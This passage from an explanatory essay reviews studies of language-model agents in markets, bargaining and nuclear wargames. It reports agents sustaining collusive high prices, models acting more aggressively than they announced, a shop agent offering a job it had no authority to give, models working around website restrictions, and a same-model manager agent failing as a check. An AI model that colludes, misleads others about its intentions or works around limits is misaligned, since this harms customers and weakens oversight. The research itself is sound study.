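units sold by firm 1 = 100 × *A* ÷ (*A* + *B* + 1)

Here *A* = e^((2 − firm 1's price)/0.25), and *B* is the same expression with firm 2's price. The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to make, so profit is units sold times the price minus 1. The formula gives these profits per round:

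| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the one-round Nash equilibrium | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92, as a monopolist owning both firms would | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66 and firm 2 charges 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

The profits are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the best response to a price of 1.92 is 1.66. As with the petrol stations discussed earlier, high prices can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. A threat to return to 1.47 forever would sustain them if each round counts at least 0.39 times as much as the one before.

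The agents did not know the formula. Each saw its costs, an upper limit on what customers would pay, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. Its prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but no suggestion to collude and no mention that the competitor was also a language model. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

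Fish and colleagues compared two endings to the opening instructions, with 21 runs of each. When the ending was a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. An instruction to avoid actions that "undermine profitability" led to higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and joint profits close to the monopoly level.

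When asked whether a lower price would sell more, agents with either prompt said yes in all 20 trials, so the reminder about undercutting did not teach them anything new. Another version of the prompt told agents that earlier profit was better than later profit. In theory, this preference makes collusion harder to sustain, but the average price was almost unchanged, at 1.685.

The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.2, slightly less than halfway from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit.

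#### Whether threats kept the prices high

High prices could arise because the agents punish each other's price cuts, or because they never discover how profitable a cut would be. To test whether the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affected the agents' choices, although the replacement also erased everything else the agent had written.

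The researchers also found that agents followed each other's price changes, and they interpret this as a pattern of reward and punishment. But the response was small. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, its competitor charged about 0.01 less in the next round. Because agents partly stick to their own previous prices, a lasting cut of 0.10 would eventually lower the competitor's price by about 0.02.

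If its rival responded proportionally to larger cuts, a firm could permanently lower its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and still earn about 39 a round, well above 33.7. Retaliation that weak would not deter a firm that noticed this. Consistent with this, when the researchers gave the two firms different prompts, the firm whose agent charged less earned more. The high prices may therefore result more from a shared failure to best-respond than from an equilibrium.

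This is uncertain because the estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and a sudden large cut might provoke a much stronger reaction. Researchers could test this by having a program cut one firm's price sharply and keep it low. Customers overpay in either case, but the remedy might differ. An agent that learned to best-respond might start undercutting its competitor, or learn to retaliate properly and so make the high prices stable.

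When the researchers asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no, so asking the model would not have exposed the problem.

### Haggling with private limits

An equilibrium is harder to determine when players don't know each other's payoffs. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models haggle over goods taken from Craigslist and Amazon listings in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. The work is from April 2026, and Yale University publicized it in December, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

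Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, a deal creates $40 of value. At a price of $85, the seller gets $25 of it, or 62.5%, and the buyer gets the rest. The seller posted the first price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to agree.

Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. The table covers the 400 listings where a worthwhile deal was possible, and the shares include only completed deals.

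| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than they did. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share, yet it also made the fewest deals.

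These are associations across five models, and nobody varied a single model's opening price to test its effect. The prompt also advised every model to open aggressively and make smaller concessions over time, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model used that advice. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

The shares show who bargained better, but not how far anyone was from equilibrium. Computing an equilibrium requires specifying what each side believes about the other's limit, and the prompts did not supply those beliefs, although the models could look up past market prices. Players can also miss a worthwhile deal without making a mistake. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when limits are private and a worthwhile deal may not exist, no voluntary trading rule can ensure that strategic players make every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

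Some mistakes can be identified without computing an equilibrium. In the other 200 listings, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than no deal. Against o3, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations, even though it could have walked away at no cost. No seller did so when o3 played itself.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to bargain. Training them to copy example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the value but made them close fewer deals. Further training with reinforcement learning restored the deal rate but reduced their share somewhat. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish walking away sensibly from accepting a harmful deal.

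In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote prompts for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations across several scenarios. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. This is compatible with the Yale result, because an agent can be friendly while conceding slowly. *PieArena* (2026) used cases from business-school courses and found that several agents matched or beat top students, though another model might still be able to exploit them.

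### A nuclear crisis without written payoffs

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. There was a small chance that an accident would replace the chosen action with a more extreme one.

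The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

| Model | Wins against other models | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

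Each percentage is out of only 14 seats, counting both seats when a model plays itself. GPT-5.2's 14% is two cases, and in both an accident turned an already extreme choice into full nuclear war. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately in its single case.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

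The way the game defined success could also have contributed. Every game had a winner, and a model could win with a nuclear strike. To decide whether such a strike is a best response, one needs to know how much worse a nuclear war is than a defeat. Suppose that a losing leader values defeat at 0, victory at 1 and nuclear war at −*L*, and that a strike brings either victory or nuclear war. The strike is better than defeat only if its chance of victory is above

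*L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

If nuclear war is as bad as victory is good (*L* = 1), the strike is a best response only if the chance of victory is above one half. If war is a thousand times as bad, the chance has to be above 99.9%. The same choice can therefore be a best response or a catastrophic error depending on *L*, which a crisis story does not specify.

#### What causes the escalation?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own wargame about two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own aims and demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. In the second, one side received additional tactical weapons, and the models again avoided war. In the third, the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

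League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives. They contrast this with an explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data that contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Both explanations can be true, since an instruction to win might lead a model to draw on the writing about coercion and deterrence.

The experiment can't settle the matter because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The early versions had no set goals, and players could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. Researchers could separate these effects by using the same models and story to test all four combinations of goal or no goal and menu or no menu. They would also need many more runs.

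The goal's effect also matters for benchmarks, because several of the payoff-table studies told the model to maximise its points. A model that seems peaceful without a goal may behave differently once a user gives it one.

#### Opponents with histories

Players in a single-round game have no earlier moves to learn from. In Payne's simulation, models formed expectations from earlier turns, and those expectations could be wrong at the most important moments.

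GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th, close to defeat and near the deadline, it chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident escalated to full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of backing down. Scoring GPT-5.2 on only the first 18 turns would probably have led to the same mistake.

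Payne argues that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation. It may also simply have reacted to the approaching loss, since it described the strike in its private reasoning as controlled and limited. Changing behaviour near a known deadline makes strategic sense, because a reputation is worth less when few turns remain. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

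Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but once the crisis had reached the nuclear level, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its consistency at low stakes was therefore poor evidence of how it would act when the stakes were high.

### A shop with no fixed list of actions

Simulations still limit what can happen. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and talked to customers. Employees of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. The model was prompted to make a profit, and the main measure of its performance was the shop's net worth, which fell.

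Researchers can estimate regret for single decisions. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, Claude replied that it would keep the request in mind. It passed up as much as $85 in profit, before delivery and labour costs. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and offered a staff discount even though nearly all its customers were staff.

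Regret for the whole month can't be calculated in this way, because nobody knows what the best possible shopkeeper would have earned. Those earnings would depend on what customers were willing to pay, how they would react to different prices and which products the shop could have found. Calculating an equilibrium would also require a model of what the customers wanted, and many of them were trying to trick the shopkeeper for fun.

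Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes better results in the second phase, when the shopkeeper ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and weeks with a loss became rare. The improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone, because Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a customer database, showed it what each item had cost and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic adds that the staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

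The more serious failures were actions that no one would have thought to list as options, so a benchmark that offers two or even 30 actions can't detect them. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the AI agents were ready to accept until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the AI shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a security guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 hourly wage was below California's minimum.

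An agent with an open set of actions can also get around a rule, whereas in a payoff-table game the software accepts only the listed moves. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Acting for a client

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted offers and haggled without checking back with them. In the market whose deals people actually carried out, the agents made 186 sales worth just over $4,000.

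All the agents in that market used Claude Opus 4.5. The company also ran three simulated versions. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The random assignment makes these two versions a good test of how much the choice of model matters, although no goods changed hands in them.

People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on prices, after adjusting for the higher prices those sellers had asked for.

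The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Clients who can't tell that their agent is losing them money are unlikely to complain or switch, so customer satisfaction would be a poor substitute for a strategic test.

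Anthropic could compare prices but could not measure how close any deal came to equilibrium. The agents had information from a short interview with each person, but this is not the same as what each item was worth to that person. One agent bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Based on the agent's information, this may have been a good deal, and it could count as a success in a price comparison.

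An agent can best-respond perfectly to its opponent and still serve its client badly if it has the client's payoffs wrong. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this problem by having employees trade books through agents and asking each person to rank ten books. After a five-minute chat with their clients, the agents ordered pairs of books as the clients did 61% of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would match 50% of the time. The company found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

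### Many copies of one model

Many benchmarks have a model play against a copy of itself. In real use, copies may also work together, supervise each other or serve thousands of separate clients. In a small example from the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to stop it from giving money away.

Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, and suspects that the shop became profitable despite the manager.

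A second agent is less useful as a check when it is a copy of the first. Suppose a trick fools any one agent 10% of the time. If a shopkeeper agent and a manager agent fail independently, the trick fools both 1% of the time. If they always fail together, it fools both 10% of the time, and adding more copies would not help.

The same arithmetic applies across companies. If a trick has a 10% chance of fooling any one shopkeeper, the chance that it fools ten unrelated shopkeepers at once would be one in ten billion, but ten copies that respond identically would all fall for it 10% of the time. The average loss is the same in both cases, so a score averaged over many separate games would not reveal the risk of all ten failing together.

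Copies of the same model can also cause harm without making an obvious mistake. In the main pricing experiments, both firms used GPT-4, and prices rose without either firm needing to know this. Fish and colleagues varied the prompts between firms but kept the same model, so those runs do not show how much of the effect came from using copies. Pairing agents from different developers and comparing their prices with those in self-play would help answer that.

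### Do game scores predict conduct in deployment?

No published study appears to have scored models against an equilibrium or a best response and then tested whether the scores predicted their behavior in deployment. The closest evidence is from GENSTRAT, where rankings from betting games carried over well to six different generated games, but those were still games with written rules and numerical scores.

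Payne sees a similar connection between a crisis simulation and earlier games. In Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with nearly 32,000 decisions, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had found Google's Gemini ruthless, OpenAI's models very cooperative and Claude flexible. GPT-5.2 fit that description when it showed restraint in the crises without a deadline, but not in those with one. The "cooperative" label would therefore have been most misleading in the games where GPT-5.2 was most dangerous. The two studies also used different generations of models, and neither observed a deployed system.

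Project Deal came closer to real conditions but compared only two models, Opus and Haiku, so any score that ranks Opus higher would have predicted the result, whether it measured poker, programming or general knowledge. Project Vend followed Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation by Andon Labs in which models run a vending business. The real shop's models, tools and instructions changed during the project, so its results could not show whether the simulation had ranked models correctly. Anthropic started the project partly because simulations can't reproduce the variety of situations that a real agent meets.

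A proper test could combine parts of these experiments. Researchers would record each model's scores on newly generated games, then randomly assign ten or more models to clients in a real market. They could check whether the game scores predicted prices and completed deals better than a general measure of ability. They would also need to count how often agents broke rules, deceived others or harmed outsiders, because an agent can earn its client more money in any of these ways.
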